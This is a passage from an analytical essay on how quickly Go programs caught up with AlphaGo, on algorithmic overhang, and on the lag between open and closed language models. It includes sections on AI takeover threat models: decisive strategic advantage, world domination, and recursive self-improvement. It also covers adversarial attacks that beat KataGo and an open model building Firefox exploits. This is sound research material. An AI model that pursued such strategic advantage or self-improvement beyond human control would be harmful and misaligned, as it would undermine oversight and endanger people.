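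Elo ratings measure only average strength. A win rate of 97% would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would rank higher still, although KataGo beats those amateurs whenever they play normally. No list of ratings can fit all three results. Self-play is similarly limited because it trains a program against opponents that play as it does, so neither side learns to build the strange positions in which the program would fail.

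The reply is correct that KataGo is still superhuman in the ordinary sense, because the adversary does not change its record against people who simply play well. Morse went further and called such attacks boring, since developers can train a program to withstand each one, and human players also make mistakes that an opponent could hunt for. The comparison with humans is less convincing. Shin lost one game, worked out what had gone wrong and changed his approach two days later. KataGo's weights stay fixed during a match, so a method that works once will probably keep working until someone retrains the program, and the results from 2024 suggest that retraining may only replace one weakness with another.

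### When each program became superhuman

All four programs eventually met the ordinary standard for superhuman play. Fine Art and ELF OpenGo played many top professionals, which gives direct evidence of their strength. The evidence for Leela Zero and KataGo comes mainly from comparisons with ELF OpenGo.

| Program | Superhuman in ordinary play | Main evidence | Worst-case reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
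| Fine Art | probably by October 2017 | even and handicap games against professionals | no public test |
| ELF OpenGo | by June 2018 | 20–0 against four top professionals | lost 3.5% of games to KataGo's adversary |
| Leela Zero | by early 2019, with help from Facebook's games | about level with ELF OpenGo | lost 6.1% to the same adversary |
| KataGo | by June 2019 | ahead of ELF OpenGo in 1,200 games | lost over 97% to its adversary in 2023, and 91% to a new one in 2024 |

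Leela Zero may have reached superhuman strength in the spring of 2018, as Pascutto said, but its games on Yike are not enough to confirm it. KataGo looks the least reliable of the four programs mainly because researchers attacked it directly. They chose it because it was the strongest program with public weights.

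## How long the followers took and what that says about keeping a lead

How far the followers lagged behind DeepMind depends on whether we count from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol or from the announcement of AlphaGo Zero. The match ended on 15 March 2016, and the four followers became superhuman between about 19 and 39 months later. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Facebook's program became superhuman less than seven months after that, and Fine Art was probably superhuman already when the announcement came.

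| Program | Superhuman by | Months after the Lee Sedol match | Months after the AlphaGo Zero paper | Published work it could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | October 2017 (probably) | 19 | 0 | first AlphaGo paper |
| ELF OpenGo | May 2018 | 26 | 6.5 | all of DeepMind's Go papers to date |
| Leela Zero | early 2019 | about 35 | about 16 | AlphaGo Zero paper, then Facebook's network and games |
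| KataGo | June 2019 | 39 | 20 | all of the above, plus Leela Zero's code |

The second column gives the dates by which good evidence existed, but the programs may have been strong enough earlier. If Pascutto was right that Leela Zero had surpassed people by May 2018, its lags shrink to 26 and 7 months. Fine Art's 13 straight wins over Ke Jie began in February 2017, only 11 months after the Lee Sedol match.

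It is also unclear when AlphaGo itself became superhuman. During the match with Lee, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, posted an essay on AlphaGo's play. In a note added to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he conceded that its loss in the fourth game had undercut part of the essay, and that people might not know for several years what truly superhuman play looked like. The first firm evidence was Master's 60 straight wins around New Year 2017. Counting from then shortens every figure in the third column by about ten months.

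The lags also include time before a group started work. Tencent started in January 2016, before AlphaGo played Lee, and needed about 20 months. Facebook's team started in early 2018 and had its result in about four months. KataGo has the longest lag in the table even though its successful run took only 19 days, so its lag mostly reflects when Wu started working on the problem.

### Why copying was quick

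Knowing that a superhuman program was possible clearly motivated Tencent, whose vice president raised the idea with Liu on the day DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui. But DeepMind published its method at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from that knowledge and how much from the paper.

Master comes closer to testing whether other groups needed a published method more than proof that superhuman play was possible. From January 2017 everyone could see that a program beat top professionals every time, but DeepMind didn't describe it until the AlphaGo Zero paper in October. In those months, Fine Art and DeepZenGo kept improving with methods similar to those in the 2016 paper. Leela Zero, Facebook's new project and PhoenixGo all came after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Leela Zero only a week after. For these groups, a usable method seems to have mattered more than the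 proof, though there are few of them and some might have started anyway.

The 2017 method was also simpler to follow than the 2016 one, and WeChat's engineers got PhoenixGo playing online in about three months. Facebook had to do some trial runs because the paper left out some settings, but this did not delay it for long.

Cheaper hardware explains less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles about every two years. By that rule, computation became cheaper by a factor of

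$$2^{26/24} \approx 2.1$$

between the Lee Sedol match and ELF OpenGo, and by a factor of only 1.2 between the AlphaGo Zero paper and ELF OpenGo. Chips designed for low-precision arithmetic, which Facebook used, could have added up to another factor of ten. Facebook still needed 2,000 of them, so what counted most was that it already owned a very large number of GPUs. KataGo ran on the same model of GPU as ELF OpenGo, and its saving therefore owes nothing to newer chips.

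### What the projects took from one another

Fine Art and ELF OpenGo became superhuman without training on another follower's games, though Facebook did use Leela Zero as a strong public opponent to test ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero's volunteers trained on stronger games generated with Facebook's released network, and Wu then drew on the games and methods of both projects for KataGo.

The four lags are therefore not independent measures of how hard it was to catch DeepMind. KataGo came 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper and would probably have taken longer if Facebook and Leela Zero had kept their work private, but nobody can say how much longer. Fine Art released neither code nor weights, so it did little to shorten anyone else's lag.

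Released weights also remove the lag for people who only want to use a program. In May 2018 anyone with a suitable GPU could download and run Facebook's network, but training a comparable one still took 2,000 GPUs and about two weeks.

### Chasing a program that had retired

DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from match play in May 2017 and published AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero later that year. It did not announce a stronger Go player until November 2019, when it introduced MuZero, a general game-playing program that slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go. All four followers were superhuman by then. So all of them except Fine Art had spent most of their time trying to match a fixed level of play.

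A group that keeps improving will eventually catch a leader that has stopped. Suppose the leader gains 100 Elo points a month for ten months and then quits at 1,000. A rival that started at the same time but gains only 50 a month reaches 1,000 in month 20, ten months after the leader. If the leader had continued at the same pace, it would have reached 2,000 by then. The rival would not reach 2,000 until month 40, 20 months after the leader, and the lag would keep growing. So a rival can be only ten months behind a leader that quit, even if it improved half as fast.

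DeepMind's own ratings allow a rough estimate of how much AlphaGo might have improved if work on it had continued. AlphaGo gained 1,119 points in the roughly ten months between AlphaGo Lee and Master, or 112 a month. It gained another 327 in the roughly nine months between Master and the larger AlphaGo Zero, or 36 a month. At the slower pace, DeepMind would have added about 235 points by the time Facebook released ELF OpenGo and about 730 by June 2019, when KataGo passed ELF OpenGo. These rates use the dates on which DeepMind showed its programs, which may be well after it trained them, and progress might have slowed further. But there was room to improve, since KataGo's 2020 run gained more than 700 points over the June 2019 network without a larger network.

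### Bostrom on gaps between rivals

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (KatjaGrace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary written for a reading group). In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, and the lags in Go fit that range.

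Bostrom argued that a lead of this length could be harmless or decisive depending on how fast capability is growing. If growth accelerates, a second project can already be on its way up when the first finishes and still be far inferior to it. One simple curve on which every gain speeds up the next is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{T - t}$$

where $C$ is capability and $T$ is the date at which the curve shoots upward. A rival follows the same curve six months later. The leader's capability divided by the rival's is then $(T - t + 6)/(T - t)$, with time in months. Two years before $T$ the ratio is 30/24, or 1.25. One month before $T$ it is 7, although the lag is still exactly six months. No real quantity grows without limit, so the curve can hold only for a while. If capability merely doubled every year, the ratio would stay at about 1.4, and if both projects were approaching the same ceiling, it would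 fall towards 1.

In Go, the gains from self-play shrank, although self-play resembles the accelerating case in that each network produces the training data for the next. ELF OpenGo barely improved in its last 500,000 training steps, and Leela Zero stopped improving. DeepMind's lead in Go also did not help it extend that lead, because a stronger Go program did not make its programmers more productive or its processors faster.

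The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed an opposing view to the same summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. He also expected such a group to sell or lease its technology, since a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. DeepMind published its Go methods instead, so the followers' speed is poor evidence about how quickly others would catch up with a leader that sold its technology or kept it to itself.

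### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Two days after the AlphaGo Zero announcement, Yudkowsky connected it to his old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for an AI system improving so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world. Hanson expected advanced AI to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, which would make it hard for one laboratory to pull far ahead.

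In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that it had learned without centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger, and that it was simple enough for DeepMind to build without a market full of suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was "not really bothering any more", all without the recursive self-improvement on which most of his argument rested. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against it. He also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible.

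Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool that can be superhuman at specific tasks, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit a line to data. In his experience, most problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He wanted to know whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and he thought one more tool was little evidence either way. In an earlier reply to Yudkowsky about Go, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson had accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance, but he thought big advances were rare and that most of the value in innovation comes from many small ones.

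Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason had to be Google's TPUs, DeepMind's private expertise, or both. Facebook built an equivalent in under seven months on ordinary data-centre GPUs, and most of the expertise turned out to be in the published papers. The method's simplicity helped DeepMind move fast, but it also made the method easy to copy. This weakens the claim that a laboratory in DeepMind's position stays far ahead, at least when it publishes. It doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's point about speed, because DeepMind still took only two years.

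KataGo fits Hanson's picture of innovation better than AlphaGo does. Its measured gains came from half a dozen moderate improvements, most of which had precedents in other projects. But those improvements followed one very large advance, the kind Hanson called rare. The four later programs also play Go, so they add no evidence on the main disagreement, which is about breadth.

### Why a short lead could still matter

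In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI will spread as industrial technology did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and that no project will suddenly leap ahead. He still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take between 3 years and about 4 months, so a lead of that length might be enough for such a conquest. At those speeds, Facebook's lag of 6.5 months would correspond to between 5 and 54 years of industrial history, which could be too little or more than enough.

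Kokotajlo also explains how a project could build such a lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Every project can use all public innovations plus those it has kept to itself. Suppose the leader makes 10 private innovations a month, its closest rival makes 8 private ones, and the rest of the world makes 50 public ones. After a year the leader can use 720 innovations (120 private and 600 public) and the rival 696. The leader's advantage grows by two innovations every month, although it produces less than a sixth of the total.

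DeepMind did nearly the opposite. If the leader in this example publishes its 120 innovations and the rival keeps its 96 secret, both can use the 720 that are then public, and the rival has 816 in total. Tencent was in roughly the rival's position, since it could read DeepMind's papers and published no comparable account of its own improvements. The time followers took to catch up in Go therefore probably understates how long a secretive leader could stay ahead.

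Kokotajlo's argument is weakest on secrecy. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed. He expects AI projects to leak less than whole economies do, and not to leak 10 to 100 times faster just because research has sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo calls this an argument by analogy and is not very confident in it. The argument also applies only to capabilities that are useful for gaining further power, which strength at Go is not.

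### More access and more performance

Pilz and colleagues offer a model in which followers catch up with old results while the leader stays ahead. They write the performance $p$ that a project gets from an investment $i$ as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into computation and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while $f_a$ converts computation into performance and improves as methods get better. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget, including the leader's, also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

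Suppose a program's strength in Elo points is $150 \log_2(E \cdot i)$, where $E$ is efficiency and $i$ is investment. A small project invests 1 unit and a large one 64. With $E = 1$, they reach 0 and 900 points. If efficiency then rises 64-fold for both, the small project reaches 900, the large one's old level, but the large one reaches 1,800, so the gap is still 900 points.

A ceiling on performance would limit the leader's gain, however. If no program could exceed 1,000 points, the same gain in efficiency would leave the two projects at 900 and 1,000. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve. The ceiling can also be practical, when performance still rises but further gains are no longer useful.

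The access effect is clear in Go, where one programmer with fewer than 30 GPUs surpassed what Facebook had done with 2,000. The performance effect is mostly missing from the record because no large company applied the better methods at its old scale. A run using KataGo's methods and as much processor time as Facebook's final network took would have been about four times as large as KataGo's whole 2020 run.

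The likely reason is that people use Go programs to study and review games, and a program that already beats every professional serves them nearly as well as a stronger one. There may also be little room left to improve, if the teacher Nate Morse is right that KataGo is within one handicap stone of perfect play. But Pilz and colleagues also note that a small advantage can be worth a lot in zero-sum competition. Go is zero-sum, and half a point is enough to win. If enough money had depended on matches between programs, a leader might have kept investing to gain a few points on the board.

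In their model, Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has the same access to better methods, then relax this assumption. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Where leaders keep their methods private, improvements spread only through leaks, staff who change employers, and rediscovery. Leaders can also increase their spending faster than others. Secrecy and faster spending growth both make the access effect slower than it was in Go, where DeepMind described its method in detail and then mostly turned to other problems.

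### Open and closed language models in late 2026

The closest current comparison is between closed language models, which people can use only through their developers' services, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Here the closed models are ahead, and their developers have kept improving them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding the first day a public closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

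As in Go, the measured lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because the model didn't change. But Moonshot had introduced the model on 24 October, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), so measured to that date the lag was only 53 days.

Several earlier open-weight models had comparable lags at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Raschka's measurements start in May 2024, and the closed models improved greatly over the period. If the lag stays within a few months while the leader keeps improving, the followers are improving about as fast as the leader, which the Go lags could not show. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more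 valuable tasks possible.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

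The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Public tests may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because developers of open models train on the public questions or similar ones. The analysis predates the current models, so the difference between the two kinds of test is more informative than the exact figures.

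A model several months behind the leading ones can still be capable of serious attacks. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. This is another case of the access effect, because the risk to a defender depends on how capable open models are, however far ahead the closed ones are.

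These lags all count from public releases, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. DeepMind similarly kept its win over Fan Hui quiet for more than three months. Such delays matter more with language models. Pilz and colleagues point out that if AI models become good enough to speed up research on algorithms and hardware, the leader can use its better models to improve its own efficiency. A private model could then extend the lead before anyone outside knew about it, which no Go program could do.

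People also dispute how much of the followers' progress is their own. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leela Zero did something similar when it trained on games by Facebook's network, though Facebook had released that network for anyone to use. According to 佘, Moonshot answered that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved further even though Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation, but it is not conclusive, since the defences may be imperfect and the new model builds on one from before they were tightened. If distillation does matter, the lag depends partly on how freely the leaders let others query their models.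 The Go followers did not have that help, because nobody outside DeepMind could query AlphaGo beyond the opening positions in its teaching tool.

Followers also need chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where developers make the leading open-weight models. Nobody has a good way to convert that imbalance into months of lag. Kimi's lag of 64 days at release suggests that the imbalance has not been decisive so far, but a supplier or government can restrict access to chips much more easily than anyone can withdraw a published method.

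## Algorithmic overhang: what the later savings show

KataGo slightly surpassed Facebook's final network using about a fiftieth of the GPU time on the same model of GPU. Facebook's machines could therefore have done far more in 2018 if anyone had known better methods. This is an example of an algorithmic overhang, the efficiency that existing hardware could gain from methods nobody has yet found or used.

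A hardware overhang is a stock of machines much larger than a new program needs. One often appears as soon as a program is trained, because training takes far more computation than running the result. ELF OpenGo played the South Korean professionals on one GPU, so the 2,000 GPUs that generated its training games could have played 2,000 such games at once. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post by hippke (2020), defines it as having enough computing power but poor algorithms, which is close to what algorithmic overhang means here. The two kinds of overhang also multiply, because if a new method trains a program with a fiftieth of the computation, a cluster that was barely large enough becomes fifty times larger than necessary.

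If the computation needed could be cut fiftyfold so soon after the first successes, those successes used methods far from the best possible. With better methods, the same machines could have supported dozens of training runs or perhaps trained a much stronger program. If other fields of AI are like Go, whoever makes a breakthrough may soon get far more out of the computers they already own.

### What a fiftyfold saving is worth in hardware

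KataGo's run took 1.4 GPU-years. Spread evenly over Facebook's 2,000 GPUs, that is

$$\frac{1.4 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}}{2{,}000} \approx 6.1\ \text{hours}$$

The work does not divide that well, because each network has to learn from games that earlier networks played. KataGo's run also trained on about 960 million positions, counting repeats. Facebook's training machine processed about 2 million every 10 to 15 minutes, so at that speed the training alone would have taken three to five days. It would have been more realistic to use the 2,000 GPUs to run 74 copies of KataGo's training side by side, with 27 GPUs each, and finish in 19 days.

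A 50-fold saving equals $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings in the computation a dollar buys. If that amount doubles every two years, as in the estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite, hardware progress would take a little over 11 years to match the saving. At that rate, a group that kept ELF OpenGo's methods would have had to wait until about 2030 for hardware prices to fall far enough.

| Saving | Doublings | Years, if hardware doubles every 2 years | Years, if it doubles every 18 months |
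|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold, over ELF OpenGo | 5.6 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| about 20-fold, the same without the Go-specific techniques | 4.3 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| 10-fold, over Leela Zero | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

These figures hold only if hardware improves at a steady pace, and only at about ELF OpenGo's strength. They also depend on ELF OpenGo being typical of the first generation of programs, although some of the saving came from removing ordinary waste, such as training longer than necessary. The amount of computing DeepMind used is too uncertain to serve as a better starting point.

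Two runs are not enough to establish a yearly rate of progress. Measured from the AlphaGo Zero paper, 20 months before KataGo's June 2019 result, a fiftyfold saving works out at about tenfold a year. Measured from the release of Facebook's prototype, it is 37-fold a year, and from the release of Facebook's final network, only four months before KataGo's result, it is an absurd 125,000-fold. These intervals depend on when each group started work and when it published. KataGo's next run began about six months after the June 2019 result and learned only 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently, so the fiftyfold saving was not the start of a steady trend.

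### Cheaper play and stronger play

A method that reaches a known level with less computation would not necessarily reach a higher level with the original amount. It might learn faster than the old method but stop improving at the same level. Small networks learn quickly and then stop improving, which is why KataGo and Leela Zero had to keep replacing theirs with larger ones.

KataGo's 2020 run used a quarter of the GPU time that went into Facebook's final network, yet it produced a 20-block network more than 700 Elo points stronger. Some of the difference may be rating inflation, and the 2020 run had newer methods, but even half that lead would be a large gain. Facebook's hardware could therefore probably have trained a much stronger program in 2018, without a larger network.

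The size of the saving depends on the level of play. KataGo's early advantage over Leela Zero was far larger at amateur level than at the strongest level its first run reached, so an estimate made at amateur level would have greatly overstated the overhang at the higher level.

### Techniques that only work in Go

The two techniques that rely on the rules of Go account for a factor of about 2.6. Without them, the saving over ELF OpenGo would be about 20-fold, or between four and five doublings.

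This leaves the overhang in Go just as large, because DeepMind and Facebook also knew the rules and could have used them, but it makes Go a less certain guide to other fields. Wu thought the gains from Go-specific inputs showed that such knowledge is far from obsolete, even though AlphaZero succeeds without it. Wherever people have such knowledge of a subject, a first system that ignores it may leave similar savings for later systems to find.

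Self-play can also produce a capable chess program on very little hardware. Braun trained one from random play in two and a half days on eight consumer GPUs, or 20 GPU-days. At 100,000 playouts per move, it scored 53% against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move. Stockfish is normally much stronger than that, and the program never played AlphaZero, so the result doesn't give a reduction in compute that can be compared with KataGo's.

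The specific settings may transfer less well than the general approach. Braun considered tuning the chess program on small Go boards, where experiments take less compute. But those games were short, the first player had a large advantage, and the network quickly learned to predict the winner, so Braun judged the results unlikely to carry over to chess. Another field could have a large overhang and still need its own experiments to find it.

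### Whether anyone could have found the savings earlier

Wu found the improvements by experimenting with AlphaGo Zero's method. In Jane Street's announcement, he wrote that he had soon accumulated ideas that each needed at least part of a self-play run to test. Nobody could have run those tests before the method existed. On this view, DeepMind's own work made the more efficient methods possible to find, so DeepMind had not overlooked them.

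Most of the measured gain came from ideas with precedents. This only partly answers the objection, because until Wu tried them, nobody knew whether ideas such as DarkForest's prediction of later moves would help a network that learned from its own games.

The objection bears on whether DeepMind should have done better, but it matters less for forecasting. If the savings can be found only after a breakthrough, they become available just when its owners have the most hardware in place and the strongest reason to look. Finding them also took little compute in Go. KataGo's two runs in 2019 and Wu's ablations used about 3.2 GPU-years in total, roughly 4% of what went into Facebook's final network. That total leaves out smaller tests and everything Wu learned from other projects, but even several times as much compute would have been modest for Facebook.

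### Modern chess programs on old computers

Hippke measured an overhang in chess by running a modern program at the speed of old computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a much later program with no neural network, could examine, to imitate a slower computer. Hippke then calculated its rating at each speed from about 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and older programs.

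Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. The 100 MHz Intel 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, manages about 70 million. With later methods, beating Kasparov would not have required a supercomputer, since Stockfish would still have been rated about 3,000 on a good desktop computer from 1997 (hippke, 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*).

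Hippke put the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000. That implies hardware doubling every 12 to 18 months, faster than the two years assumed above for Go. The overhang shrinks on still older machines, because even an excellent program can do little on a very slow computer. The test kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for such old hardware.

This saving is in the computation needed to play, whereas KataGo's was in training. The chess test leaves out the computation developers used to improve Stockfish over the years, so it does not show how much computation it would have taken to find those improvements in 1994. It does support the idea that a program can first beat a champion long before programmers know how to use the hardware well.

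### Measured progress outside games

Researchers have made similar measurements for image recognition and language models. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which compares how much computation two methods need to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes this gain as a function $f(C)$. If the old method needs computation $C$, the new one needs only $C/f(C)$. For ELF OpenGo and KataGo, $C$ is 74 GPU-years and $f(C)$ is about 50.

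Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier estimates. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, by a factor of 700. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7.

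| What became cheaper | Period | Total saving | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Language models, Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Language models, Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Small language models, Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | about 44-fold, if the two factors multiply | 1.9-fold |
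| Reaching GPT-2's level, Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last column spreads each total evenly over its period. Gundlach and colleagues quote a slightly higher rate for Ho's estimate, 2.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). The estimates differ partly because the studies define equal performance differently and cover models of different sizes.

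Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for research (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Neither of them gave a factor that can be compared with KataGo's.

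### Gains that depend on scale

A large efficiency gain does not always mean there was a large overhang on the older hardware, because the gain can grow with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

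A better balance between model size and amount of data contributes another factor of 3.7 in their estimate, and other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total gain comes from the two changes that matter more in larger runs. For a small run of $10^{16}$ operations, the total might be only 20-fold. A developer in 2012 who already knew about transformers would therefore have gained much less than the headline figures.

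These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is about a million times $10^{16}$ operations, so a small error in the measured trend would change the factor of 352 considerably.

KataGo's fiftyfold saving avoids this problem because it needs no extrapolation to larger hardware. Facebook actually used 74 GPU-years to train ELF OpenGo, and KataGo matched the result with less. But in both fields, the measured saving depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. In Go, the overhang is fiftyfold compared with ELF OpenGo and tenfold compared with Leela Zero.

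In their experiments, multiplying the gains from separate improvements gave a predicted combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Wu suspected that the product from his own ablations, 9.1, was too low, but this result suggests it could instead be too high.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that scale matters less if a company measures its progress every few months. In his made-up example, a company triples its training computation in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale, it would have measured 2.5. The bias is small because the budget only tripled, whereas Gundlach's comparison covers more than a decade of growth. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

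### What would make an overhang usable quickly

In Go, researchers could find savings quickly because the tests were short and the score was clear. Facebook's 2,000 GPUs could have run about 100 of Wu's two-day ablations at once. The main limit on the search for better methods was therefore how many people had ideas and time to try them.

AI systems that do research could relax that limit. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

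More researchers, human or artificial, still need computers on which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computation for experiments})^{0.45}$$

If AI multiplies the labour by ten and the computation stays the same, progress speeds up by $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5 times. A tenfold speed-up would also require ten times the computation. If the most valuable improvements have a visible benefit only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, experiments will need much more computation than Wu's did.

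How much AI already speeds up this research is disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, arguing that a company has good reason to buy more computation for its researchers when they become more productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can hardly settle the question.

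Cunningham and colleagues ask when such research would keep accelerating without extra people or hardware. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the AI systems. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first subscript when the second rises by 1%. The condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

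The first term is the direct effect of past progress, and it is usually well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The second is the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the first term is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%, then the sum is $0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Efficiency then keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. To pass the threshold, the 0.8 would have to rise above 1.4.

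From limited public data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on a general index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to become a self-reinforcing loop. They put the actual gain at roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, and it seems to be rising. An overhang could still produce a large one-off gain below this threshold, as it did in Go, where there was no such loop.

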